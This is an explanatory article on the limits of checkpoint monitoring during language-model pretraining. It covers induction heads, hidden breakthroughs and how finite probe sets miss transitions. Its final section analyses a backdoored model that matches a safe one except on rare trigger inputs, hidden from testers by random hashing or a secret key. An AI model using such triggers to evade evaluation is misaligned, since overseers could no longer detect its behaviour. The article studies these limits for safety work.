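# Can a Finite Probe Set Rule Out Unobserved Transitions During Pretraining?

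## What would it mean to certify that nothing changed during pretraining?

Pretraining is the long first phase of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. During this phase the model develops abilities and dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Most of the learning is gradual, but there are occasional transitions, in which the way the model computes something changes quickly compared with the training before and after.

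Researchers look for transitions by saving copies of the model as it trains and running every copy on the same fixed inputs. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that this work could let developers watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training. A developer who sees no jump in the results might want to cite that in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How well this supports the safety case depends on what "nothing changed" means, and it can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

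### The parts of a monitoring run

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. In each training step, the developer draws a batch of passages from the training mix (the distribution of text used for pretraining), computes the average loss, and shifts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, slightly in the direction that lowers that loss.

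*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives 210,000 steps and 7.05 trillion tokens for the first phase of training its 375-billion-parameter model, or about 34 million tokens a step. The developers logged the loss at every step, but each batch contained different text. The training mix can also change. When the run moved to a second phase with new data, its loss levels were no longer directly comparable with the earlier ones.

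A probe set is a fixed, finite collection of inputs on which researchers measure every checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. (Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for an activation classifier, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations.) A checkpoint statistic is any number researchers compute for each checkpoint, such as the average loss on the probe set or a measure taken from the weights. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so nobody keeps one for every step. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses checkpoints saved at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, with more of them early in training because behaviour changes fastest then.

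Suppose a team plans to train a model on one trillion tokens. Before training, it holds out 2,000 passages drawn at random from the training mix. It completes the probe set with 100 arithmetic problems and 100 strings of random tokens, each string repeated once. The team saves a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, 100 in all, and computes three statistics for each: average loss on the passages, the share of arithmetic problems the model gets right, and how well the model continues the repeated strings.

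The team also has to know how much its measurements normally fluctuate. Hardly any of the fluctuation is measurement error, because the same weights on the same inputs give the same number, up to rounding. It comes from the weights, which every batch pushes in a slightly different direction. A common way to account for this is to compare each value with its neighbours. *K2-Horizon* measures how far the loss is above its rolling median, in units of the rolling median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median). This method detects upward spikes, but a team looking for transitions also needs to watch for sudden falls, since a new ability lowers the loss.

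Suppose the team sets its threshold at five such units in either direction, and no statistic crosses it over the whole trillion tokens. There may have been no transition, or there may have been any number of unobserved transitions, meaning transitions that move no checkpoint statistic by more than its normal noise.

### Induction heads, a transition in plain view

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes the best-known case of a visible transition. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, brings information forward from some of the earlier tokens. The paper studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer model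 cannot do it. The earlier head records at each token which token came before it. The later head finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies that token forward.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, through training. It uses 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, each roughly twice as far into training as the last. It records every snapshot's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, all from different texts. It also measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, as a rough gauge of how well the model learns from earlier text in the passage.

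That measure was below 0.15 nats early in training. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through a large run, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the right token about one and a half times as probable on a typical prediction. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, the only place where the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

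Two changes happening at the same time does not prove that one caused the other, so the researchers changed the architecture to let a single layer do the matching. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing a head from the finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it, whereas interfering with the head's formation tests whether that formation caused the ability. The evidence is weaker for the large models. Olsson and colleagues note that two changes coinciding is less surprising when there are only 15 points in time to look at.

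By 2025 the open question was when such heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on one billion tokens each, saved 30 checkpoints per model, and varied the batch size (passages per step) and the context size (tokens per passage). Their main probe was a string of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second copy, they measured the share of a head's attention that went to the token that had followed it in the first copy. The prefix-matching score is the average of this share over the string. During training the score stays flat, then rises, then levels off, and they took the start of the rise as the moment of emergence.

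The number of training tokens at emergence is about 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where B is the batch size and C is the context size. For Pythia, a public family of models with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, this gives 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 390. Across 35 models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed points correlated at 0.986, and model size made no detectable difference. The Pythia models were among the 35, so they are not an independent test of the formula. Fitted on four fifths of the models, the formula predicted the rest with an R² mostly between 0.8 and 0.9.

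Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated training data in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs, and how reliably the second token follows it again. When the second token followed only one time in ten, induction heads never formed, however often the first recurred.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the time until induction heads emerge in a simplified two-layer model grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, however, the heads emerged after fewer steps when contexts were longer. To explain a similar conflict with another study, which used an artificial task, Aoyama and colleagues suggested that longer stretches of natural text supply more tokens per step and more repetitions, which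 outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right earlier token. That explanation seems plausible here too, but it means a forecast from one setting may not carry over to another.

Where the formula does hold, a team can place its checkpoints around the expected window before training starts, but only because it knows which change to look for. Repetition is so common in text that this change bent the overall loss curve, and researchers had already worked out in smaller models what the mechanism does and could build a test for it. Olsson and colleagues remark that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the same curve.

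### Three claims behind "nothing changed"

Back to the team with the quiet record. When it reports that nothing changed, it could be making any of these claims:

(a) nothing changed on the probe set;

(b) nothing changed on average over the distribution from which the team drew its probes;

(c) nothing changed on any input.

Anyone with the checkpoints can verify claim (a) by rerunning the 2,200 inputs and comparing the results. But a flat average doesn't show that every probe stayed flat, because gains on some probes can cancel losses on others. Olsson and colleagues found both gains and losses in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads formed, the model got better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

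Claim (b) is an inference from a sample to a population, so it needs probes drawn at random from that population. The team's 100 handwritten arithmetic problems have no underlying distribution to generalise to. Even random probes can miss a change by chance. If a change affects one passage in 500, there is about a 2% chance that 2,000 random passages include no affected ones.

Claim (c) is universal, so one exception refutes it. Suppose a certain string appears in one passage out of ten million, and the model abruptly learns a new response to it that lowers its loss by 3 nats on those passages. Its average loss over the training mix falls by less than a millionth of a nat, so (b) is true for any practical purpose, but (c) is false. A disposition that appears only under a rare condition would fit this pattern, which is why people who worry about dispositions tend to want (c) and are bothered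 when they get (a) instead.

There is also a gap between the distribution the probes are drawn from and the inputs that matter. A developer may care about the requests users will send, or about a handful of dangerous topics, and the training mix may contain little of either. Coverage is the share of the inputs of interest that resemble at least one probe closely enough to share its mechanism. A large random sample of web text can cover web text very well but cover almost no long exchanges in which the user slowly changes the subject.

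### A size, a set of inputs and an error rate

Taken literally, even claim (a) is false for almost any run, because every training step shifts the weights, which slightly changes the loss on practically every probe from one checkpoint to the next. Training outside the sharp part of a curve also matters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, although the induction score rose sharply in a narrow window. Replacing samples in that window with influential ones from earlier or later stages worked just as well as using the window's own, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples there. These results suggest that the model had been accumulating the change throughout training.

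The useful question is whether any change larger than a stated size occurred. Whoever issues a certificate has to choose that size and state its unit (nats of loss, percentage points of correct answers, or something else), the inputs it covers, and how often the procedure behind the certificate would be wrong. A usable certificate might read, "On English encyclopaedia text, the average loss departed from its trend by no more than 0.02 nats at any checkpoint, and a procedure like ours is wrong about this at most one time in twenty." Without the size, the statement is false. Without the set of inputs, nobody can tell whether it is claim (a), (b) or (c), and without the error rate, a reader cannot distinguish a careful study from one that got lucky with ten probes.

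These choices conflict. The team in the example compares three statistics at about 100 checkpoints, or about 300 comparisons. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team would expect three false alarms from a run in which nothing changed. It raises the threshold to avoid them, but larger changes then go undetected.

Such a certificate also doesn't rule out slow change. A model whose loss on the probes falls smoothly from 3 nats to 2 has learned a great deal without any transition. A dangerous ability is probably no less dangerous for having developed slowly; the main difference is that people had more chances to notice it.

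### Four ways a transition can escape

1. No probe touches it, because the new mechanism runs only on inputs unlike any in the probe set. A model learns to inflect Georgian verbs, and the probe set contains no Georgian.

2. Its effect disappears in an average over many inputs that did not change. Five of the 2,000 passages contain chess notation, the loss on those five falls by a full nat, and the average falls by 0.0025 nats against a normal wobble of 0.01.

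3. The statistic has already saturated, so it has no room left to move. A model that has memorised the answers to all 100 sums switches to a general method of adding, and its score is 100 before and 100 after.

4. It comes and goes between two checkpoints. At 303 billion tokens the model starts copying misspelled names from the text instead of correcting them, by 308 billion it has stopped, and the team saved checkpoints at 300 and 310.

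Adding probes fixes only gaps in coverage, such as the missing Georgian. To keep averaging from hiding changes, researchers can record the loss on every input separately, as Olsson and colleagues did. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports localised drops in the losses of individual tokens underneath a smooth overall curve. When a metric saturates, researchers need a statistic with more range. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy does not change when a model moves the right token from 50,257th place in its ranking to second, while the average rank of the right token does.

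The remedy for gaps between checkpoints is to save more often. The usual schedule, dense early and sparse later, helps only with early transitions, and it can be too coarse even for those. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed two Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each and found that a signature in the weights of one head in the induction circuit jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, together with the behaviour. The checkpoints were too far apart to show which changed first. The earliest checkpoint of OLMo, another open model, is at 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues think its induction heads had probably formed by then, in which case no checkpoint shows the model before they formed.

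Transitions also happen late in pretraining. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch particular items from earlier in a long text, in 45 checkpoints of the successor model OLMo-2. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. This was a single run, and the abruptness may depend on its settings. Widely spaced checkpoints caught the rise because it was large and lasting. They are about 86 billion tokens apart on average, more than thirty times the length of the whole 2022 window for induction heads.

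## How often do models change without the usual curves showing it?

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in a large training run. The evidence comes from a handful of experiments, mostly on small models, that found changes a smooth or flat curve did not show. The affected inputs were already in the measured data, but the way researchers averaged, scored or timed the measurements hid the changes. These experiments therefore bear on claim (a), that nothing changed on the probe set.

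### Two sudden changes can add up to a gradual one

Suppose that predicting a certain kind of sentence takes two skills, and lacking either one adds 1 nat to the model's loss. The model learns each skill along an S-shaped curve. At step t, the added loss from lacking skill A is 1 / (1 + e^((t − 1,000)/100)). Skill B follows the same curve 400 steps later.

| Step | Cost of lacking A | Cost of lacking B | Total |
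|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,800 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each skill makes about three quarters of its fall within 400 steps. The total falls from 1.88 to 0.12 over 800 steps, dropping by 0.40 to 0.48 nats in every 200. Someone looking only at the last column would see a steady decline and have no reason to guess that there were two skills. If fifty skills were learned at different times, each would account for 2% of the fall.

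Recording the loss on each input separately helps when different inputs depend on different skills. It doesn't help here, because both skills act on the same sentence and the smooth column already lists that sentence's loss.

### Splitting the loss of a single example

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method for finding changes that the usual curves miss. Training moves a model with nine million weights through a space of nine million dimensions, one for each weight. POLCA picks out a few dozen directions in that space and works out how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement along each direction.

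The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction around the current weights. Its top eigenvector is the direction of sharpest curvature. At regular intervals during training, the researchers compute the top eigenvector, leaving out any direction they already have, and add it to their list. They expect these directions to correspond to distinctions the model is learning to make. Along some of them, though, the weights only swing back and forth, so the researchers drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

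Next they divide up the loss. Between two checkpoints, the change in one example's loss that they credit to one direction is approximately

s × d + ½ × c × d²

where d is how far the weights moved along the direction, s is the slope of that example's loss along it, and c is the curvature of that example's loss along it. If the weights move 0.1 units, the slope is −2 and the curvature is 4, the direction gets credit for −0.2 + 0.02, or a fall of 0.18 nats. Another example, whose loss is flat along the same direction, gets nothing from the same movement. Computing c exactly for every example would cost too much, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature over the whole dataset. The estimate makes little difference, and they got similar results from the first term alone.

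Adding up these credits from checkpoint to checkpoint gives one curve per example per direction. The researchers then run a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which groups curves of similar shape and sets aside those that fit no group. They cluster each direction separately, so a token can sit in one group along one direction and in a different group along another. (The local learning coefficient, or LLC, also comes from how the loss behaves around the current weights, but it condenses that into one number for the whole model.)

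### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew what it should find. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. Their test set had 1,250 sums with four-digit answers, giving 5,000 digits to predict. They measured the loss on each digit every 20 steps, or about 500 times, although a table of settings in the same paper gives an interval of 5 steps. They used 50 directions.

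To compute 347 + 285 = 0632, the model has to know which column each digit belongs to, and carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. Clusters of the plain loss curves largely matched the digit's position, because the model learns the four positions at visibly different times, but they did not match whether the digit involved a carry. In the best plain-loss cluster, 51.4% of the digits involved a carry. With random numbers, a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column just under half the time, so a cluster based on position alone would have about the same percentage.

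Clustering the POLCA curves along the first direction separated out the thousands digit, and clustering along the second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits involved a carry. In the best carrying cluster along any direction, 97.3% of the digits involved a carry. That cluster contained about 74% of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to some cluster.

POLCA had an advantage because its best cluster was chosen from 50 directions, whereas the plain loss had only one set of clusters. That probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. An earlier method, Loss Change Allocation, divides the loss among individual weights instead of curved directions. It also had 50 options to search, in this case weights, and its best cluster reached 79.2%.

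They also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning changes that come after the ordinary loss has levelled off. They found the point where each curve's slope changes most sharply, and called a cluster hidden if that point came after step 1,000 on average. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters were hidden, compared with none of the plain-loss clusters.

This count depends heavily on the choice of directions. When Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced the curvature directions with random ones, they still found a cluster that was 90.2% carries, but only 3.1% of the clusters had a late breakthrough. Someone who tried random directions first might have concluded that very little happens after step 1,000. The researchers regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

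It is also unclear what a sharp drop in loss along one direction shows. The ordinary loss on the carrying digits stays smoother than the split curves, so movement in other directions partly cancels the jump or fills in around it. The evidence that the model learned carrying this way is that the clusters match a known skill. A stronger test would block movement along the carrying direction during training and check whether carrying fails to develop. Olsson and colleagues did something similar when they changed the architecture to help induction heads form.

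### The same method on Wikipedia

For ordinary text, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, for 14,000 steps and about 115 million tokens. They followed 12,600 test tokens through about 70 checkpoints, 200 steps apart. They began with 30 directions and dropped 4 along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average 6,656 of the 12,600.

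Wikipedia text has no correct labels to check the clusters against, so the researchers labelled them by grammar. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two parts of speech accounted for 70% of its members at any of these four positions, for example "the token after a punctuation mark". Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the examples nearest the middle of each cluster.

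One cluster consists of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Its loss drops abruptly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens declines smoothly. Along another direction, the loss on one of two clusters rises when the loss on the other falls, usually by less. One cluster contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("Paris, the capital of France"), and the other contains similar-looking noun phrases that do something else, such as items in a list. An average over both would show only the net change. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill it identified was finishing nouns that take up several tokens.

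The figure of 22 out of 26 counts directions with a cluster that a grammar tagger can describe, whether or not anything abrupt happened there. The results for the arithmetic model include the share of clusters with late breakthroughs, but the evidence for the Wikipedia model is a selection of individual curves. The labels also omit skills unrelated to parts of speech, and the researchers think the directions they set aside probably contain some of these skills.

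### Smooth loss over jumps in short phrases

Saphra had already worked on an example of this in a different kind of model, the masked language model BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They studied attention heads that focus on a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the verb that goes with a noun.

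In ordinary BERT, the change was visible in the loss, which fell steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps in every seed. But this one drop contained two transitions. The grammatical heads appeared first, and shortly afterwards the model's score jumped on a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

Chen and colleagues found hidden jumps in a model they had altered with a penalty that stopped the grammatical heads from forming. They wanted to see what the model would do without those heads. From about step 6,000, its loss on held-out text declined smoothly. The researchers also took short fragments of various lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one word in each, and measured how much probability the model gave to the hidden word. These scores jumped at different times, first for the longest fragments and then for progressively shorter ones, but the held-out loss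 showed no corresponding steps. This is good evidence that a model can go through a series of transitions while its loss declines smoothly, although the researchers had deliberately handicapped this one.

In ordinary BERT, the scores for all fragment lengths appeared to jump together. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be an illusion, because they were saving checkpoints less often at that stage, and several transitions between the same two checkpoints look like one. The problem was worse with MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models, five of which come with intermediate checkpoints. The grammatical heads had already formed by the 20,000-step checkpoint, so those checkpoints cannot show when or how fast the heads formed.

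### Scores that reach their ceiling

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained a classifier on the activations of every layer of the billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, to distinguish sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, rose from 59% before training to 94% at step 4,000. It was 95% at step 36,000, which would suggest that nothing relevant happened in the last 32,000 steps.

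He then added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to push the classifier's accuracy below 60%. This threshold kept moving after the accuracy had stopped changing, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of the movement came from a change in the overall size of the activations, since a given amount of noise does more damage to small numbers than to large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the threshold was nearly flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

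A better example from the same paper is a second classifier with a harder task. Its sentence pairs describe the same action but differ in one mild word that alters the moral meaning, as in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". To prevent the classifier from memorising words, he trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy on the unseen type was 55% before training, about chance, then reached 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off at around 82% by step 9,000. So the model was still learning to represent moral meaning in context for several thousand steps after the first classifier had stopped showing any change. The rise was gradual, not a transition, and the result comes from one author's work on one family of models.

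The clearest case of models that differ despite nearly equal scores comes from further training, not pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables, one on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", and one on non-moral prose by Darwin. The first classifier scored 74 or 75% on all three. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise, even after he corrected for scale, though the correction removed about two thirds of the gap. The 95% interval for its remaining difference from the fable copy ran from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

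Ceilings also affect tests of what a model can do. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, a study of OLMo-3-7B, scores maths problems both by whether the model gets the right answer at least once in 32 attempts and by whether it gets it on the first. The 32-attempt score levels off during pretraining while the first-attempt score lags far behind. This happens because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will solve it at least once in 32 independent attempts about 97% of the time. If its success rate then rises to 50%, the 32-attempt score can only go from 97% to 100%. A team tracking only this score would miss a fivefold improvement in reliability.

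### Abilities that appear and then fade

A model can also lose abilities it learned earlier in training. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five random seeds, and tracked its performance on a range of small tests. It learned most word associations and kept them. On three of the eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell sharply in every seed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 24% on ending a sentence in the right place, from 87% to 66% on what follows a modal verb such as "can" or "must", and from 89% to 64% on adjective order.

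A team that began saving checkpoints after the collapse would see a model bad at ending sentences and would probably assume it had never been any better. To find the cause, Li and Sreedhar compared peak and final checkpoints from two further runs, using a technique that swaps internal activations to see which ones matter. In both runs, the first three layers accounted for the collapse and a single attention head was critical, but the critical head differed between runs. They present the result as a source of hypotheses and make no claim about larger models.

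*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports an earlier example of this pattern, from experiments on synthetic data in which a model could predict correctly either by using examples in its input or by relying on information stored in its weights. The model first learned to use the examples, then lost that ability and came to rely on its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout the switch because both strategies gave correct answers and relying on the weights eventually worked better.

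Widely spaced checkpoints can still show a lasting change, as they did with OLMo-2's retrieval heads, but they can miss a temporary one. If an ability lasts for 2,000 steps and checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, there is a 60% chance that no checkpoint captures it, assuming the ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two checkpoints. Adding checkpoints after seeing the results requires training the model again from an earlier checkpoint.

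### Features that keep changing after the score stops

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) started from model activations, whereas all of the studies above started from a loss or a score. It used a crosscoder, a network that learns to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, of which only a few are active on any given token. The list had 16,384 features. Each feature has a separate strength for each checkpoint, so it can be strong in a late checkpoint and absent from an early one. Without the shared list, researchers would have to learn features for each checkpoint separately and then guess which ones correspond.

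The text the crosscoder learns its features from limits what it can find. For Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the researchers sampled 400 million tokens from each model's own pretraining data, the Pile for Pythia and Dolma for OLMo. For BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, they sampled the same amount from another web collection, mC4, in proportion to the ten most common languages in BLOOM's training data. They then studied the features that mattered most for subject–verb agreement, which they judged by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop if a feature were set to zero.

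Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. Many of the important features were the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, as the matching scores would suggest, but some groups of features mattered at only one of those checkpoints. Features that mattered early tended to detect particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones tended to detect grammatical classes. For example, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its estimated effect at the final checkpoint and 1% at 4 billion tokens. BLOOM's accuracy was about the same at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, but by the later point the languages written in Latin script shared many more of the features they relied on.

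Bayazit and colleagues compare three snapshots at a time, and the last two Pythia snapshots are 282 billion tokens apart. The preposition feature could have formed over a few thousand steps or over the whole interval. So the study shows that the model's internals changed while its score stayed flat, but not whether any of the changes were transitions.

The researchers also picked checkpoints by looking for shifts in agreement accuracy and average activations, then picked features by their effect on agreement, which excluded any feature unrelated to it. Rare text was probably missed even before this selection, because text that makes up one in ten million training tokens contributes only about 40 tokens to a sample of 400 million, likely too few for a feature to form.

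### Why none of this gives a rate

The figure closest to an answer is the 35.5% from the addition model, which is a share of clusters. The number of clusters depends on the directions and on the clustering algorithm's settings. The figure doesn't measure how many transitions occurred per billion tokens, or how many of those mattered. The abilities involved include carrying a digit and choosing between "to" and "from". Researchers disagree about whether the changes that matter for safety would be large enough to show up in the usual curves anyway, and evidence from such small skills cannot settle that.

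The K2-Horizon model has more than 9,000 times as many parameters as the Wikipedia model, and its first phase of training used about 60,000 times as many tokens. More skills and more training time might mean more hidden transitions, each a smaller part of the total, or large batches and slow, repeated exposure might smooth the transitions out. Nobody can tell which from a three-layer model. Kangaslahti and colleagues name two obstacles to scaling up: the compute needed to calculate curvature, and the need for closely spaced checkpoints. They are fairly optimistic about the first because a choice of directions that takes less compute still found carrying. But random directions, which take the least compute, missed nearly all the late breakthroughs. Crosscoders need less compute, about 12 hours on one GPU to compare three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, but Bayazit and colleagues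 expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters when there are many checkpoints to compare.

Even when these methods work, the test data limits what they can detect. On Wikipedia text, Kangaslahti and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 300 of the 12,600 test tokens, so a skill that affects fewer than about one token in 42 cannot form its own cluster, however sharply the model learns it. If none of the 12,600 tokens require a skill, no choice of directions can reveal it.

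## How many probes would coverage take?

A short formula gives the number of random probes needed to be fairly sure of including some text that requires a particular skill. The number is smaller than one might expect, but averaging the results removes most of the benefit.

### The chance that every probe misses

Let ε be the share of passages in the training mix that a new mechanism affects. One random passage misses that region with probability 1 − ε, so m independent random passages all miss it with probability

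(1 − ε)^m

For small ε this is very close to e^(−mε), which equals 5% when mε = ln 20, or about 3. So a team that draws m passages and finds none affected can conclude with 95% confidence that the affected share is below about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% refers to the procedure. If the true share were 3/m or more, a sample with no affected passages would turn up at most one time in twenty.

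In general, finding an affected input with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε draws, where ε is the share of inputs affected (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). If one input in a thousand is affected, the first hit takes 1,000 draws on average, but a 95% chance of a hit requires 2,996 draws and a 99% chance requires 4,606.

The team with the trillion-token run has 2,000 random passages, and its other probes don't count here. If it records the loss on each passage separately, and no passage's loss moves by more than half a nat between neighbouring checkpoints, it can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of passages in the training mix moved that much in any such interval. This is useful in a certificate because it limits how much of the text can have changed sharply. But 0.15% of a trillion tokens is 1.5 billion tokens, about thirteen times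 as much text as Kangaslahti and colleagues used to train their Wikipedia model.

Covering 1,000 separate rare regions takes only about three times as many random draws as covering one. If each region makes up one passage in a million, 3 million draws would give a 95% chance of hitting any given region, but would miss about 50 of the 1,000. About 9.9 million draws would give a 95% chance of hitting all of them.

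### What averaging throws away

If one such region accounts for one excerpt in a million, about 3 million random excerpts give a 95% chance of including at least one from it. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens per checkpoint, which takes a lot of compute but is possible.

Now the model abruptly learns something, and its loss on those excerpts falls by 2 nats. The average over the whole training mix falls by 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Every other excerpt also changes a little between the two checkpoints, some up and some down, and the standard deviation of these changes is, say, 0.1 nats. The average over m excerpts then has a standard error of 0.1/√m. For the fall to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance,

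√m = (1.96 × 0.1) / (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 98,000

so m is about 9.6 billion excerpts. That is 3,200 times as many as it took to include one affected excerpt, and it comes to 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly five times the training run. Even then the measured fall would cross the threshold only about half the time, since random error makes it look smaller as often as larger. An 80% chance would take about 20 billion excerpts.

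In practice the fall would be harder to detect, because this calculation assumes that the average loss on the rest of the text stays constant. If the true average fluctuates by 0.01 nats from one checkpoint to the next, adding excerpts only measures that fluctuation more precisely. The fall is 5,000 times smaller than the fluctuation, so no number of excerpts would make it stand out.

The original 3 million excerpts would have been enough if the team had looked at the largest falls. A fall of 2 nats is 20 standard deviations. If ordinary changes follow a bell curve, the largest fall among 3 million excerpts would be about half a nat, so the affected excerpt would be at the top of a list sorted by the size of the fall. Real changes probably have more outliers than a bell curve, so the list would include some false leads. The team could discard many of them by checking whether the fall lasts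 into the next few checkpoints.

Sorting doesn't help when the change on each excerpt is small, such as a fall of 0.1 nats, which is one standard deviation. Clustering can still find it. Among 30 million random excerpts, about 30 come from the region, and their average has a standard error of 0.018, so the fall is 5.5 standard errors. In the average of all 30 million, the same fall is about 0.005 standard errors. But the clustering has to group those 30 excerpts without anyone knowing that the region exists, and it has to allow clusters that small. With the minimum of 300 members that Kangaslahti and colleagues used on Wikipedia text, finding this region would take 300 million excerpts.

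### Two models that give the same answers

The miss formula also limits what a tester can learn from a model's answers, no matter how the tester analyses them. Srivastava shows this by comparing a safe model with one that gives identical answers except on trigger inputs. These inputs make up a share ε of the test distribution but a larger share δ of the inputs in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car where it seldom snows and sell it to someone who drives in snow every day.

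Let L be how much worse the unsafe model behaves on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risks of the two models in use then differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tester's m random inputs is a trigger, and the tester sees the same answers whichever model is being tested. Any estimate the tester gives must be on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the two models, and therefore off by at least δL/2 for that model. If a coin flip decides which model the tester gets, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time. The expected error, for whichever model is worse for the tester, is therefore at least

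(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If ε is one in a million, δ is 1% and L is 1, a tester using 2,000 random inputs to distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of 1% has an expected error of at least 0.25 percentage points.

This bound applies to passive testers, who draw their inputs from a fixed distribution. Adaptive testers choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. To stop them from homing in on the triggers, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so every input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it. The expected error is then at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε). This second bound is much weaker because triggers scattered at random are as rare in use as in testing. As a result, δ drops out, and with ε at one in a million the guaranteed error is at most one in four million. To make triggers common in use and still hide them from an adaptive tester,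 the proof needs a cryptographic assumption, under which only someone with a secret key can construct a trigger.

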